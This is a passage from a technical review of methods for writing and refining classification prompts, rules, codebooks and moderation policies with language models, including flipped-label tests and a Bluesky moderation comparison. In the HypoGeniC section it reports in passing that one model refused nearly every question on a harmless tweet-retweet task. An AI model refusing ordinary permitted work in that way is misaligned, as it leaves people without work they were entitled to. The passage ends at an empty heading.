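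ERGO responded with keyword rules, which failed on posts that used the same words in a different discussion. GEPA did better, at 68.7%, with more general guidance to look beyond individual words, because a discussion of "scientific facts" may be part of a religious debate.

The batch size probably made this worse. A batch of 20 contains about one post from each group, and at 67% accuracy it yields six or seven errors, most involving different pairs of classes. A rule based on one post is likely to reflect that post's vocabulary. Larger batches helped in a separate test across the eight datasets, where batches of 50 averaged 86.1% and batches of five averaged 84.9%. The number of rounds mattered less, as one round averaged 85.2% and ten rounds averaged 85.5%.

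Demonstrations avoid the need to choose between keywords. A whole post also shows tone, subject and the kind of argument people are having, and the executing model can use whichever of these helps it classify the new post.

### Predicting when rules will help

Cui and colleagues propose that rules help when a task meets three conditions:

- The errors reveal a distinction that keeps recurring.
- A few rules can express it, either because most errors involve one pair of classes, as in TREC, or because many pairs share the same distinction, as in CLINC150.
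- The rules repair errors without damaging answers that were already correct.

Where errors are scattered over many unrelated pairs, they recommend demonstrations or a broader search such as DSPy's.

As a rough measure, they calculated the share of the demonstration baseline's errors that fell in the three most confused pairs. It was 60.7% for TREC and between 16.7% and 17.9% for Yahoo, 20 Newsgroups and MASSIVE. But it was only 22.3% for CLINC150, where ERGO won, so the share alone would hardly have identified CLINC150 as a task that suits ERGO. The measure is uninformative for two-class tasks, because only two confusions are possible and both are counted.

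They then tried six datasets they had not used to develop the conditions. The table gives accuracy (%) for the three strongest methods that don't rely on random examples.

| Dataset and number of classes | Errors in top three pairs | Type of error, according to Cui and colleagues | Diverse demonstrations | DSPy | ERGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, film reviews (2) | 98.0% | one pair, obvious | 93.9 | 93.1 | 92.8 |
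| Tweet Sentiment (3) | 82.3% | one pair, subtle | 67.8 | 66.3 | 67.0 |
| AG News (4) | 69.3% | one pair, obvious | 88.7 | 88.4 | 87.1 |
| CSQA, common-sense questions (5) | 27.6% | scattered | 82.6 | 81.7 | 81.1 |
| News Category (20) | 15.6% | shared distinction | 62.8 | 64.0 | 63.8 |
| Banking77, customer questions (77) | 11.0% | scattered | 77.3 | 77.6 | 76.7 |

ERGO did not come first on any of the six datasets. Cui and colleagues count the three with a low share as a success for their test, because under the test a low share means ERGO should not be used, and ERGO didn't win on them. But predicting that ERGO would never win would have been right on all six, without looking at any errors.

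There is weak evidence that ERGO does a little better on finer categories. It came second on Tweet Sentiment and News Category, the two datasets with a supposedly subtle or shared distinction. On News Category, its rules reduced the number of "PARENTING" articles misfiled under "PARENTS" from 49 to 20. ERGO scored 0.8 points lower than diverse demonstrations on Tweet Sentiment and 1.0 point higher on News Category. On the other four datasets, it scored 0.6 to 1.6 points lower.

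On balance, the test describes the results better than it predicts them. The categories fit seven of the original eight datasets (the exception is Ethos, where DSPy did slightly better), but the researchers devised them from those datasets. The researchers also give no measure for telling an "obvious" distinction from a "subtle" one, so it is easy to call a distinction obvious after the rules have failed to help. The condition about damage can't be checked in advance, because checking it requires writing the rules and scoring them. Checking the test properly would require someone to sort new datasets by reading the errors before anyone ran ERGO.

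This objection doesn't undermine their practical advice, which is to start with diverse demonstrations, read the errors, try a rule if a pattern appears, and keep it only if it helps on held-out examples. Testing rules separately would make the last step easier. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text*, do this with rules that each stand alone. When a rule misfires, a model adds an exception to it, and when no rule covers a missed case, the model writes a new one. The system stores each rule's prediction on every validation example, so it can score any combination of rules without further model calls and leave out rules that do more harm than good.

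### Rules for hundreds of classes

Rules may work better on tasks with many overlapping classes than ERGO's results suggest. In *From Confusion to Clarity*, Gupta, Giri and Talur (2026) wrote a separate rule for each commonly confused pair of classes and tested the rules on tasks with 100 to 351 classes.

The largest task is classifying a catalogue of products from the online shop Flipkart. The executing model, Qwen3-32B, made 3,564 errors on the training set. For each error, a model wrote a note on what should have indicated the right class. It then combined the notes for each pair of confused classes into a rule, which produced 455 rules. For a new product, the system first finds ten likely classes and adds the ones that Qwen3-32B tends to confuse with them. The prompt then includes only the rules for those classes, about 28 on average, and no demonstrations.

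On Flipkart, the rules raised macro-F1 from 74.2 to 76.7 out of 100, with the same candidate classes in the prompt. The gain was 4.1 points on academic papers and 0.6 on contract clauses. These improvements are modest, but the rules achieved them without demonstrations. The Flipkart prompts grew from about 1,300 tokens to 7,100.

The amount of data may explain why the rules worked here. Flipkart has about seven training errors for each selected pair, so the model could ignore details that appeared only once. With half of the training data or less, the full system scored only about 70.

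Rules could not fix every error. The catalogue has one class called "Car Interior & Exterior" and another, under a different heading, called "Car Interior". Of the 737 remaining errors, 114 were products from the first class that the classifier put in the second, and no rule can separate two classes that mean the same thing.

These results are also a reason not to use DSPy for every task with many classes. Its MIPROv2 optimiser scored 62.4 on Flipkart, below the 65.5 that Qwen scored with a plain list of all the classes.

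### Separating the rules from the demonstrations

ERGO's results are hard to interpret mainly because its prompts contain both demonstrations and rules, and a good score could come from either. Cui and colleagues therefore ran versions in which the inducing model could rewrite only one part of the prompt, with three runs on each of the eight datasets.

| What the model could rewrite | Average accuracy (%) |
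|---|---|
| Everything | 85.57 |
| Instruction only | 85.18 |
| Rules only | 85.42 |
| Demonstrations only | 86.24 |

Demonstrations alone scored highest, although the difference from the full version isn't significant. Rules alone did almost as well as the full version. On average, combining the two adds no measurable benefit over using either alone.

TREC is the exception. The version with only demonstrations lost 5.5 points there, so it must have gained about 1.6 points on average over the other seven datasets. Cui and colleagues take the loss as evidence that explicit rules are essential for TREC. However, the baseline with 20 diverse demonstrations and no rules scored 89.3% on TREC, nearly as high as full ERGO, so the inducing model probably just picked poor demonstrations.

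An optimiser meant to write only instructions may also include demonstrations, as GPT-3 did in APE's experiments. In *Teach Better or Show Smarter?*, Wan, Sun and colleagues (2024) examined ProTeGi's best prompt for a task about the order of adjectives. The prompt contained an explanation of the order, followed by four examples copied from the data. It scored 84.5% in full, 71.0% without the examples and 80.5% with the examples alone.

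In the same study, choosing demonstrations helped more than rewriting instructions. PaLM 2, an older Google model, scored 60.3% on a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Its accuracy rose to 68.1% with ProTeGi's instructions, 72.9% with well-chosen demonstrations, and 77.3% with both. The demonstrations included the model's own reasoning, which a class label alone doesn't provide, so the gap might be smaller for classification.

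Rules probably won't make a support team's classifier more accurate than good demonstrations would, but a manager can read and correct them. That is a reason to choose rules when the scores are equal, provided that the rules are correct. *From Confusion to Clarity* reports that its three authors checked 50 of their Flipkart rules and accepted 87.3% of them on average, rejecting about one in eight as wrong, misleading or unhelpful.

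### From Sonnet to Haiku

Cui and colleagues also gave the prompts Sonnet had refined to Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper model. Haiku averaged 74.1% with the starting prompt, 82.4% with prompts it had refined itself and 82.9% with Sonnet's. The last two scores don't differ significantly, so a team could refine its prompts once with the stronger model and then run them on the cheaper one.

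Almost all of the gain again came from two datasets. Sonnet's prompts raised Haiku's accuracy from 51.4% to 86.2% on TREC and from 48.9% to 85.6% on Ethos. On the other six, the changes ranged from a loss of 2.0 points to a gain of 2.4. The prompts also included demonstrations, so the experiment doesn't show that the rules alone transferred.

Other models gained less from running ERGO themselves. Mistral Large 3 improved from 54.8% to 83.4% on Ethos but only from 58.6% to 60.0% on TREC. Gemma 3 27B, a smaller open model from Google, stayed at about 41% on TREC. Neither received Sonnet's prompts, so it isn't clear whether they failed to find the rule about organisations or failed to follow it.

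## Instructions written with labels removed or flipped

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to learn from labelled questions that TREC counts companies as "human beings". But on the sales calls, 100 labelled snippets improved the average description by only about one point. So a rule in an induced instruction may come from the examples, or it may be one the model would have written from the task's name alone. Readers can't tell which from the instruction itself, because both kinds of rule sound equally sensible.

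### HypoGeniC and its bank of hypotheses

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Generation with Large Language Models*, hoped to find patterns in labelled text that researchers didn't already know. (This is a different Zhou from the one who led the work on APE.) Their method, HypoGeniC, keeps a bank of one-sentence hypotheses, for example that tweets with a link get fewer retweets.

1. The model reads ten labelled examples and writes the first hypotheses. The bank has room for either 3 or 20.
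2. The model classifies each training example several times, using a different high-ranking hypothesis each time. The program then updates the rewards of those hypotheses.
3. If enough of them get the example wrong, it goes into a pool of mistakes.
4. When the pool contains ten examples, the model writes new hypotheses from them. The bank keeps the old and new hypotheses with the highest rewards.

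The reward for a hypothesis is

r = accuracy so far + 0.5 × √(log t / n)

where n is the number of examples the model has classified with that hypothesis and t is the number of training examples it has reached. The second term favours hypotheses with little testing behind them. Suppose t is 100. A hypothesis that is 70% accurate on 80 examples has a reward of 0.82, while one that is 60% accurate on 10 examples has a reward of 0.94, so the newer one ranks higher for now. Its bonus shrinks with each test, and it drops down the ranking if its accuracy doesn't improve.

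There are four ways to classify new text with the finished bank. The simplest uses the most accurate hypothesis. Another has the model pick the relevant hypotheses, classify the text with each, and weight the votes by training accuracy. In the other two, the model sees some training examples that each hypothesis got right and uses the hypothesis whose examples are most like the new text.

The table gives accuracy (%), averaged over Claude 2.1, Mixtral and GPT-3.5-turbo. "First hypotheses" means the best hypothesis from the initial bank, before any learning from mistakes.

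| Task | Zero-shot | Three demonstrations | First hypotheses | HypoGeniC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe colour (invented, 6 classes) | 39.3 | 67.7 | 98.7 | 99.3 |
| Fake hotel reviews | 45.3 | 54.1 | 62.2 | 68.0 |
| Which headline got more clicks | 56.7 | 58.4 | 53.7 | 61.8 |
| Which tweet got more retweets | 31.3 | 37.0 | 54.9 | 61.9 |

The tweet baselines are too low because one model in each of the first two columns refused nearly every question. The HypoGeniC figures are inflated because each is the best result over all bank sizes, numbers of training examples and ways of classifying. With all 200 training examples and only the most accurate hypothesis, the averages on the three real tasks are 62.0, 58.0 and 59.2, and the advantage on headlines disappears.

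Many of the hypotheses matched published research, for example that fake reviews use more emotional language. Zhou and colleagues argue that the models weren't relying on memory, because they did badly on the same tasks without hypotheses. But a model might have learned in training that fake reviews are more emotional and still not use that information until a prompt mentions it. The experiment didn't compare these hypotheses with ones a model wrote without seeing any examples.

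### Five tasks without examples

Liu, Yu and He (2024) made that comparison in *On the Role of Model Prior in Real-World Inductive Reasoning*. They used five two-class tasks: genuine and fake hotel reviews, healthy and unhealthy online comments, funny and unfunny Reddit posts, chest X-rays with and without pneumonia, and pictures that do or don't lead a model to report an object that isn't there. Each task has equal numbers of examples in both classes, so guessing scores 50%.

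For each task, GPT-4o wrote five rules with each of three methods:

- *Direct prompting* puts 30 labelled examples in one meta-prompt.
- *Iterative refinement* starts the same way, then runs three rounds in which the model sees its five most accurate rules so far and tries to improve on them.
- HypoGeniC uses 50 examples and learns from mistakes.

The researchers then reran each method with the examples removed from the meta-prompt, leaving a task description and a request for rules. The table gives accuracy (%) averaged over the five tasks and three runs.

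| Method | Best rule, with examples | Best rule, without | Average rule, with examples | Average rule, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 68.56 | 68.62 | 62.72 | 62.12 |
| Iterative refinement | 70.20 | 70.38 | 66.68 | 66.76 |
| HypoGeniC | 67.18 | 68.66 | 63.04 | 63.76 |

Removing the examples made almost no difference. The same was true of Qwen2-VL-72B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which the researchers tested only with direct prompting. Qwen's best rules averaged 63.8% with examples and 65.0% without, while Gemini's averaged 64.1% with them and 64.4% without. Nine people who compared pairs of rules slightly preferred those written without examples. Some pairs are nearly identical. GPT-4o, for instance, wrote with and without examples that truthful hotel reviews often mention good and bad aspects of the stay.

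The averages hide some differences between tasks. Examples raised the score of the best refined rule for funny posts from 67.0% to 69.8%, but slightly lowered the score on X-rays with all three methods. The largest change was on hotel reviews with HypoGeniC, from 69.2% down to 62.4%, though that result varied a lot between runs.

Some of the rows marked "without examples" still relied on labels. Iterative refinement and HypoGeniC ranked the rules by their accuracy on labelled data, and picking the best of five rules also takes labels. The average rule under direct prompting is therefore the cleanest comparison, and there examples added 0.6 points. Labels were more useful for ranking rules. Without any examples in the meta-prompt, refinement raised the average rule from 62.1% to 66.8%, which fits APE's success with proposing many instructions and keeping the best.

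The executing model might also have hidden a difference, since it could use its prior knowledge of unhealthy comments instead of a bad rule. To check this, Liu and colleagues removed the task from the classification prompt and asked only whether the input matched the rule. The best rules then averaged 66.0% with examples and 66.9% without.

### Flipped, random and missing labels

The researchers next gave GPT-4o the examples with every label reversed, so that the fake reviews appeared under "truthful" and the genuine ones under "deceptive". They scored the resulting rules against the correct labels. If the model had just described the examples as labelled, a rule that would otherwise have scored 69% should have scored about 31%. The best rules averaged 65.2%, and the average rule fell only from 62.7% to 60.0%.

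That result came from showing the examples in two groups, one for each class. When each example had its label beside it, the best rules averaged 67.9% accuracy with correct labels and 67.5% with reversed ones. Random labels, and examples from only one class, also changed accuracy by less than three points in most cases. The main exception was reversed labels on hotel reviews, which lowered accuracy by about 4.5 points and changed nearly half of the predictions. GPT-4o probably has a weaker prior about fake reviews than about insults.

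In a smaller experiment, the researchers gave the model six supposedly positive texts and asked it to write a rule describing positive sentiment and list the texts that supported the rule. To see how the model handled examples that didn't fit, they replaced up to five of the six with negative texts and ran each version 50 times. With five replaced, the model typically cited only the one text that was positive.

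Ignoring the labels is sometimes reasonable. If every comment labelled "unhealthy" is polite and every comment labelled "healthy" is an insult, the most likely explanation is that someone swapped the labels. But the model's instructions didn't mention the conflict, and a team whose labels differ from ordinary usage would get instructions that follow ordinary usage.

### An ordinary convention and an arbitrary one

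A task description already makes some rules likelier than others. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) builds a hypothesis generator on this assumption. In the notation used earlier, with d for the description, an ideal reasoner would weigh an instruction I by

P(I | S, d) ∝ P(I | d) × P(S | I)

The first factor is how plausible the instruction is before seeing any examples, and the second is how well it explains the labels.

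Suppose the support team's messages also show which plan each customer is on. One possible rule is that a message is urgent if something is broken. Another is that it is urgent if the customer is on the Basic plan, perhaps because the company is about to close that plan. Suppose also that, given only the word "urgent", the first rule is 10,000 times as plausible as the second.

If the team follows the ordinary convention, an inducing model can write the first rule without seeing any messages, so the labelled examples only confirm it.

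Now suppose the team follows the Basic-plan rule and labels 95% of messages correctly. It labels a broken feature on another plan "routine", and does the same with a crash report from a Premium customer. Each label that contradicts the ordinary rule in this way makes the Basic-plan rule 0.95 / 0.05 = 19 times as plausible relative to it. Three contradictions give a factor of only 6,859, so it takes four, with a factor of 130,321, to overcome the prior. If the two rules disagree on half of the messages, about eight random examples should contain four contradictions.

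GPT-4o was far from this ideal, since 30 reversed examples barely affected it. The calculation also assumes that the model considers the Basic-plan rule, because a model that never proposes the rule can't discover how well it fits.

### Rules that a model can't know in advance

Artificial tasks show that models can learn from labels when the task name doesn't supply the answer. In HypoGeniC's shoe task, the model sees a customer's age, height, gender, clothes and bag, and predicts which of six shoe colours the customer will buy. The correct colour is always the colour of the customer's shirt. All three models found this rule, which explains their near-perfect scores. Mixtral missed a few because it sometimes ignored the rule and chose a colour for "variety". But matching clothes is a familiar idea, so the rule is easy to think of.

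*Hypothesis Generation via LLM-Automated Language Bias for ILP* (Yang, Wu and Yue, 2025) used harder rules. In *Shoes*, a pair suits business if it meets all the conditions on either of two lists. One list is synthetic leather, a casual style and great comfort. *Zendo*, adapted from a psychology experiment, involves coloured pieces on a grid, and a rule may require a small blue piece touching a red one. Each dataset had 80 training examples, with 10% of the labels flipped, and guessing would again score 50%. The table compares HypoGeniC with a version of iterative refinement in which the model writes its rule as code.

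| Model | *Shoes*, HypoGeniC | *Shoes*, code | *Zendo*, HypoGeniC | *Zendo*, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51.7 | 96.7 | 73.3 | 50.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 75.0 | 98.3 | 68.3 | 60.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70.0 | 95.0 | 70.0 | 46.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.3 | failed | 46.7 | failed |

Each score is based on only 60 predictions, so gaps of ten points could be luck, but the near-perfect *Shoes* scores can't come from the name of the task alone. The code version had easier input, with each attribute listed separately, but did no better than guessing on *Zendo* with two of the three models. In one *Zendo* run, HypoGeniC produced an incorrect rule about having at least two green pieces, which scored 55%.

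HypoGeniC's scores stayed fairly steady as the share of flipped labels rose from 0% to 20%. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the model relying more on its own abilities than on the rules. They also cite earlier work by Qiu and colleagues, in which the model had no prior knowledge to rely on and 12.5% more noise lowered accuracy from 71.2% to 50.9%.

*HypoBench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a larger benchmark from the group behind HypoGeniC, includes generated datasets on subjects such as college admissions and voting, with labels that follow known rules. Some are made harder by noise, irrelevant details or rules that combine several conditions. The best model found 93.8% of the true rules in the simplest versions, but the best result in the hardest was 38.8%. In one voting example, the labels depended on features such as opposing corporate tax cuts, but a model's hypothesis mentioned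 universal healthcare and climate action. That hypothesis reads more like general knowledge of American politics than a description of the data.

Newer models show a similar unevenness. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026) tests whether models can work out rules while playing text games. Models that stated the rules better also tended to play more efficiently. The correlation was 0.54 across 48 combinations of model and task, compared with 0.85 for people. GPT-5.4-mini showed this pattern most clearly. Some models may have succeeded by recalling similar cases rather than working out a rule.

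A model may not follow a rule even when the rule is correct, as Si and colleagues found with GPT-3. *From Reasoning to Learning* (He and Chen, 2025), a survey of research on rule learning, likewise reports that models apply unfamiliar or counterfactual rules less reliably than ordinary ones.

The models that Liu and colleagues tested all date from 2024, so their exact figures are out of date. No one seems to have published a repeat of the flipped-label test with a current reasoning model, and the result is hard to predict. A stronger model should detect contradictions more easily, but it has also learned more about what an unhealthy comment usually looks like. Sonnet 4.5's success with TREC at least shows that a newer model can abandon its first guess when given its own mistakes alongside the correct answers.

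### Instructions from unlabelled questions

In *Strategy-Induct*, the label-free method from Chen and colleagues, the model first writes a plan for answering each example question. It then combines the questions and plans into one instruction for the whole task. A short phrase, such as "Similar Movie Recommendation", identifies the task for the model.

The table gives average accuracy on the 23 reasoning tasks over all 20 model configurations, calculated from the published scores.

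| What the model used | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Short phrase only | 78.8 |
| Instruction from three unlabelled questions | 79.7 |
| Instruction from one unlabelled question and a plan | 80.6 |
| Instruction from three unlabelled questions and plans | 82.1 |
| Instruction from five unlabelled questions and plans | 81.7 |

The gain extends to stronger models such as OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, which rose from 88.9% to 91.3% at its highest effort setting. The plans account for most of the improvement on average, but not on every task. When asked to choose the more sarcastic of two sentences, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 50% with the short phrase and 76% with an instruction written from unlabelled questions, whether or not it had written plans first. The instruction written with plans listed irony, exaggeration and other signs of sarcasm, all of which the model already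 knew.

These results show that a model can write a useful instruction without labels, but they don't measure what labels would add, because Chen and colleagues removed the answers from their main baseline too. The tasks also favour the method, since a logic puzzle can be solved from the question alone, while a model can't tell from a crash report that a particular company labels it routine.

### Two controls for an induced instruction

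A team can find out what its labels contributed by writing two more kinds of instruction. One uses the same meta-prompt with the examples removed, leaving only the task and class names. The other uses the same examples with their labels shuffled at random, which preserves the messages and the number in each class but breaks the link between messages and labels. The inducing model, executing model and held-out examples should stay the same. The team should write about five instructions of each kind and compare their average scores, since a single instruction may be unusually good or bad.

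| Result on held-out examples | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| All three score about the same | The model wrote what it already believed |
| Real and shuffled labels tie, and both beat the names alone | The messages helped, but the labels didn't |
| Real labels beat both controls | The instruction contains something learned from the labels |

With two equally common classes, shuffling leaves about half of the labels correct, so reversing them all is a stronger test. A low score with shuffled labels doesn't show that correct labels helped, because the false labels may have misled the model. To show that, the instruction written from correct labels also has to score higher than the one written from the class names.

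Detecting a small difference between instructions takes a lot of held-out data. Suppose the real instruction scores 84% on 200 messages and the name-only instruction scores 80%. If they disagree on 20 messages, the real one is right on 14 and the other on 6. Two equally good instructions would produce a split at least that uneven about 12% of the time. With 800 messages and the same proportions, they would very rarely do so.

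The messages that the name-only instruction gets wrong are worth reading. Some will be mislabelled, but a cluster of similar ones, such as crash reports marked "routine", may reveal a convention that the class names don't convey, and those are the examples to give the inducing model.

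## Codebooks and moderation policies revised from labelled data

Many organisations already have a written guideline for sorting text, so a model doesn't have to write one from scratch. Instead, a person or a model can revise the existing guideline where labelled decisions show that it is unclear or wrong.

### How people write and revise a codebook

A codebook defines each class and explains how to label borderline cases. *Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2024) recommends giving each class a one-sentence definition, notes on what does and doesn't belong, and examples of both. In one codebook for news from Pakistan, a riot is a violent clash between two sizeable groups, or a crowd that turns violent. A note adds that neither group can be a state force, so a clash between students and the police is a "violent political demonstration".

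The Crowd Counting Consortium, which tracks protests in the United States, counts rallies in support of a person or issue as protests, while CAMEO, a scheme for coding political events, does not. A model given only the word "protest" can't determine which definition applies, and even with the full codebook it may use its own definition instead. Halterman and Keith found that four small open models, all now obsolete, didn't follow codebooks reliably.

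Human annotation teams usually refine a codebook by labelling the same texts, measuring how often they agree, discussing the differences and rewriting whatever caused them. If someone joins later, the team compares the newcomer's labels with the established ones and explains the mistakes. Kim, Islamaj and colleagues (2025), in *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators*, point out that a model needs a written version of what people learn from this training. Some conventions are hard to guess. In the NCBI Disease Corpus, a set of labelled medical abstracts, "tumour" counts as a disease, but GPT-4o often skipped it. GPT-4o's F1 score on the corpus was 0.36 with a short prompt and 0.46 with the original guidelines. It rose to 0.50 after the model revised the guidelines from its errors on a few documents, and to 0.58 when a human expert made the revisions.

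### Revising medical guidelines from ten documents

Kim, Kim and Aizawa (2026), in *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation*, tested automatic revision more widely. The models had to find every mention of a disease, chemical or other entity in medical abstracts and give it a type. This is harder than classifying a whole text, because the model also has to mark exactly where each mention starts and ends. The method repeats three steps:

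1. **Annotation.** The model labels ten documents using the current guidelines.
2. **Evaluation.** A program compares the results with the established labels. The cycle ends if F1 reaches 0.9 or the latest revision brought no improvement, in which case the program discards that revision.
3. **Revision.** The program finds the most common kind of error. The model compares those errors with mentions it labelled correctly, explains the difference, turns the explanation into an if-then rule with an exception, and adds the rule to the guidelines.

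The table gives F1 on 100 other documents from each dataset.

| Dataset | Model | Short prompt | Original guidelines | Revised guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCBI Disease | GPT-5 | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| NCBI Disease | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| NCBI Disease | DeepSeek | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| BC5CDR (chemicals, diseases) | GPT-5 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| BC5CDR | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
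| BC5CDR | DeepSeek | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| BioRED (six types of entity) | GPT-5 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| BioRED | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| BioRED | DeepSeek | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.54 |

The original guidelines, written by people, added 0.12 on average, and the revisions added another 0.02. Four of the nine gains from revision were statistically significant, but Kim and colleagues used one-sided tests, which test only for improvement. With two-sided tests, only GPT-5's gain on BioRED would clearly be significant.

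One of GPT-5's revisions shows why the gains were small. The model had missed "microcephaly, mental retardation, and short stature" in a description of a family, so it added a rule to label each item in such a list. On the ten documents, errors of this kind fell from seven to one, and five errors of another kind disappeared. But the model then began to label "copper accumulation" in a description of Wilson's disease, which the corpus doesn't label. Ten documents are too few to reveal most side effects like this. Still, both rounds with GPT-5 on BioRED cost only about $4 and took 28 minutes.

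### Experts and the cases that divide models

That cycle needs established labels, which a new project doesn't have. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, had several models label the same data to find cases worth an expert's time. Their project sorts what maths tutors say into 29 kinds of teaching move, such as giving a hint or praising a result, plus "none". Two education experts wrote an initial codebook by January 2026. They then labelled data, discussed disagreements and revised the codebook until July.

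For the experiment, six models from different companies applied the January codebook to 6,595 new utterances. The disagreement on an utterance u is

D(u) = −Σ p_c log₂ p_c / log₂ n

where n is the number of models and p_c is the share that chose class c. The score is 0 if all six agree and 1 if they choose six different classes. An even split between two classes gives 0.39, and an even split between three gives 0.61.

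He and colleagues tried three ways for the experts to help GPT-5.6 Sol revise the codebook:

- **Editing.** The model rewrote the entries using the contested utterances, and the experts accepted, rejected or edited its changes for 12 classes.
- **Answering questions.** The model looked for patterns in the disagreements and wrote six questions about each of 12 classes, such as where one class ends and a similar one begins. It then revised the codebook from the answers.
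- **Labelling with reasons.** The experts labelled 120 contested utterances without seeing the models' answers and explained each choice. The model revised 24 entries, with instructions to take new rules only from the experts' reasons.

The six models then used each codebook to label the 4,032 utterances that the experts had labelled between January and July. The table gives average accuracy over eight ways of combining the models' answers.

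| Codebook | Time per expert | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Initial, January | – | 53.4 |
| Revised by the model alone | none | 53.1 |
| Editing, better of two versions | 0.9 hours | 53.7 |
| Questions, best of four versions | 3.0 hours | 60.5 |
| Labels with reasons | 2.8 hours | 64.9 |
| Experts' final version, July | about 300 hours for the whole project | 57.8 |

Labelling with reasons beat the July codebook by 7.1 points. It helped most with the ten classes the models disagreed on most, where weighted F1 (an average that gives common classes more weight) rose from 0.295 to 0.568, compared with 0.429 for the July codebook.

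But the result doesn't show that three hours can replace six months. The experts did all three tasks after finishing the July codebook, so their reasons drew on what they had learned while writing it. They also did the labelling with reasons last, after practising on the other two tasks. The test labels may have put the July codebook at a disadvantage too, because the experts didn't update settled labels when they changed the rules. But that codebook came out of discussions of the same utterances, which should have helped it. The study covers one project and two experts, so it would be worth repeating with experts who are new to the data.

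Editing probably failed because the model had to guess which side of a boundary was correct, and polished wording can make a wrong guess hard to notice. In the sales study, too, people's edits to the model's text added less than a point on average. A simpler mistake may also explain the failure. The meta-prompt for the editing version swapped the descriptions of two codebook fields, one for similar cases that don't qualify and one for borderline cases that do, so some of the examples may have shown the opposite of what the experts meant.

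The models couldn't resolve the disagreements without experts. In a preliminary test, He and colleagues adapted ProTeGi to use labels the models agreed on instead of expert labels, and accuracy fell from 55.0% with the initial codebook to 51.2%. They also had two copies of GPT-4o debate the experts' conflicting labels, but the debates reached the experts' eventual decision only about half the time.

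Disagreement between models seems to be a good sign that a case is unclear. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated classification tasks from 14 political science studies with 13 models and three human coders. The models disagreed most on the texts that also divided people. Clarifying a vague codebook increased agreement among people and between people and models.

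Reviewing only the cases on which models disagree can't catch mistakes that all the models share. If six models all wrongly label a TREC question about a company as "entity", they don't disagree, so no expert sees the question. A team should therefore also check a random sample of the cases on which the models agree.

### Written policy or past decisions

A platform that moderates posts usually has both a written policy and a large store of past decisions. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky, many with images. The posts came in four sets of 1,000: random posts, posts that Bluesky had labelled as harmful, unlabelled posts that closely resembled those, and posts from organisations such as news outlets and universities. Two of the researchers judged every post, and a third settled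 their disagreements. They found that 2.7% of the random posts, 83.7% of the labelled posts, 34.6% of the similar unlabelled posts and none of the organisations' posts were unsafe.

The full written policy is about 3,000 words long and contains definitions of the classes, Bluesky's community guidelines, and detailed rules with exceptions. Bluesky doesn't publish the rules its human moderators use, so the researchers had Claude write part of the policy from the documentation of Hive, the image classifier behind Bluesky's automatic labels.

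The alternative prompt had only the short definitions, ten of Bluesky's past decisions for each of nine classes, and ten safe posts. Majumdar and colleagues chose these precedents at random, by how typical they were of their class, or by how similar to the new post. Typical precedents generally worked best. The table gives F1 for detecting unsafe posts.

| Model | Random posts, policy | Random posts, precedents | Lookalikes, policy | Lookalikes, precedents |
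|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

Bluesky's own system scored 0.22 on the random posts. The two forms scored nearly the same. Gemini's lead of 0.01 on the random posts amounts to about one false alarm, since only about 25 of those posts were unsafe.

The scores are similar, but the kinds of error differ. On random posts, precedents raised the share of unsafe posts that Gemma caught from 67% to 92%, but the share of its flags that were correct fell from 42% to 31%. GPT-5.6 Terra's results moved in the same direction, while Gemini's barely changed. Precedents may therefore suit a platform where people review every flagged post, and a written policy may suit one that acts on flags automatically.

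Majumdar and colleagues don't give separate scores for each kind of violation, but the disagreements suggest where each form works better:

- **Rude or intolerant posts favour written policy.** On the posts that Bluesky had labelled, there were 27 that Gemma called safe with the policy and unsafe with precedents. The human judgements supported the policy in 22 of them. Many contained mild insults or political argument, which the policy explicitly allows. The rule that ERGO found for Ethos drew a similar line between swearing and attacking a group.
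- **Some offensive posts favour precedents.** In the other five cases, precedents caught posts that the policy had missed, including one with a slur. Five cases are too few to identify a type.
- **Sexual drawings are unclear.** Precedents moved 31 posts from "porn" to "figurative", the class for sexual cartoons and art. The written policy puts animated pornography in the first class and art with explicit sexual themes in the second, so the text doesn't settle these cases. Past decisions might, but Majumdar and colleagues don't report which label was right.

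Across ten models, choosing precedents by similarity to the new post instead of using typical precedents raised the share of safe random posts wrongly flagged from 13.6% to 28.7%, and false flags for rudeness more than doubled. The safe precedents came from organisations, which rarely write like ordinary users. A casual but harmless post may therefore have looked more like the harmful examples than the safe ones.

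The comparison also favours the written policy because the researchers judged posts by Bluesky's published definitions, while the precedents reflect Bluesky's actual decisions. The researchers' judgements differed from Bluesky's decisions on about one in six of the posts Bluesky had labelled, so a model that learned perfectly from the precedents would still have lost points.

Cost is a clearer reason to prefer the policy. Classifying all 4,000 posts with Gemini cost $41 with the full policy and $113 with typical precedents. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the policy cost $63 and the precedents cost $2,001. Prompts full of harmful images can also trigger a provider's filters. When the prompt contained precedents, Gemini refused 11.4% of requests about the posts that Bluesky had labelled.

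### Does the text explain the decisions?

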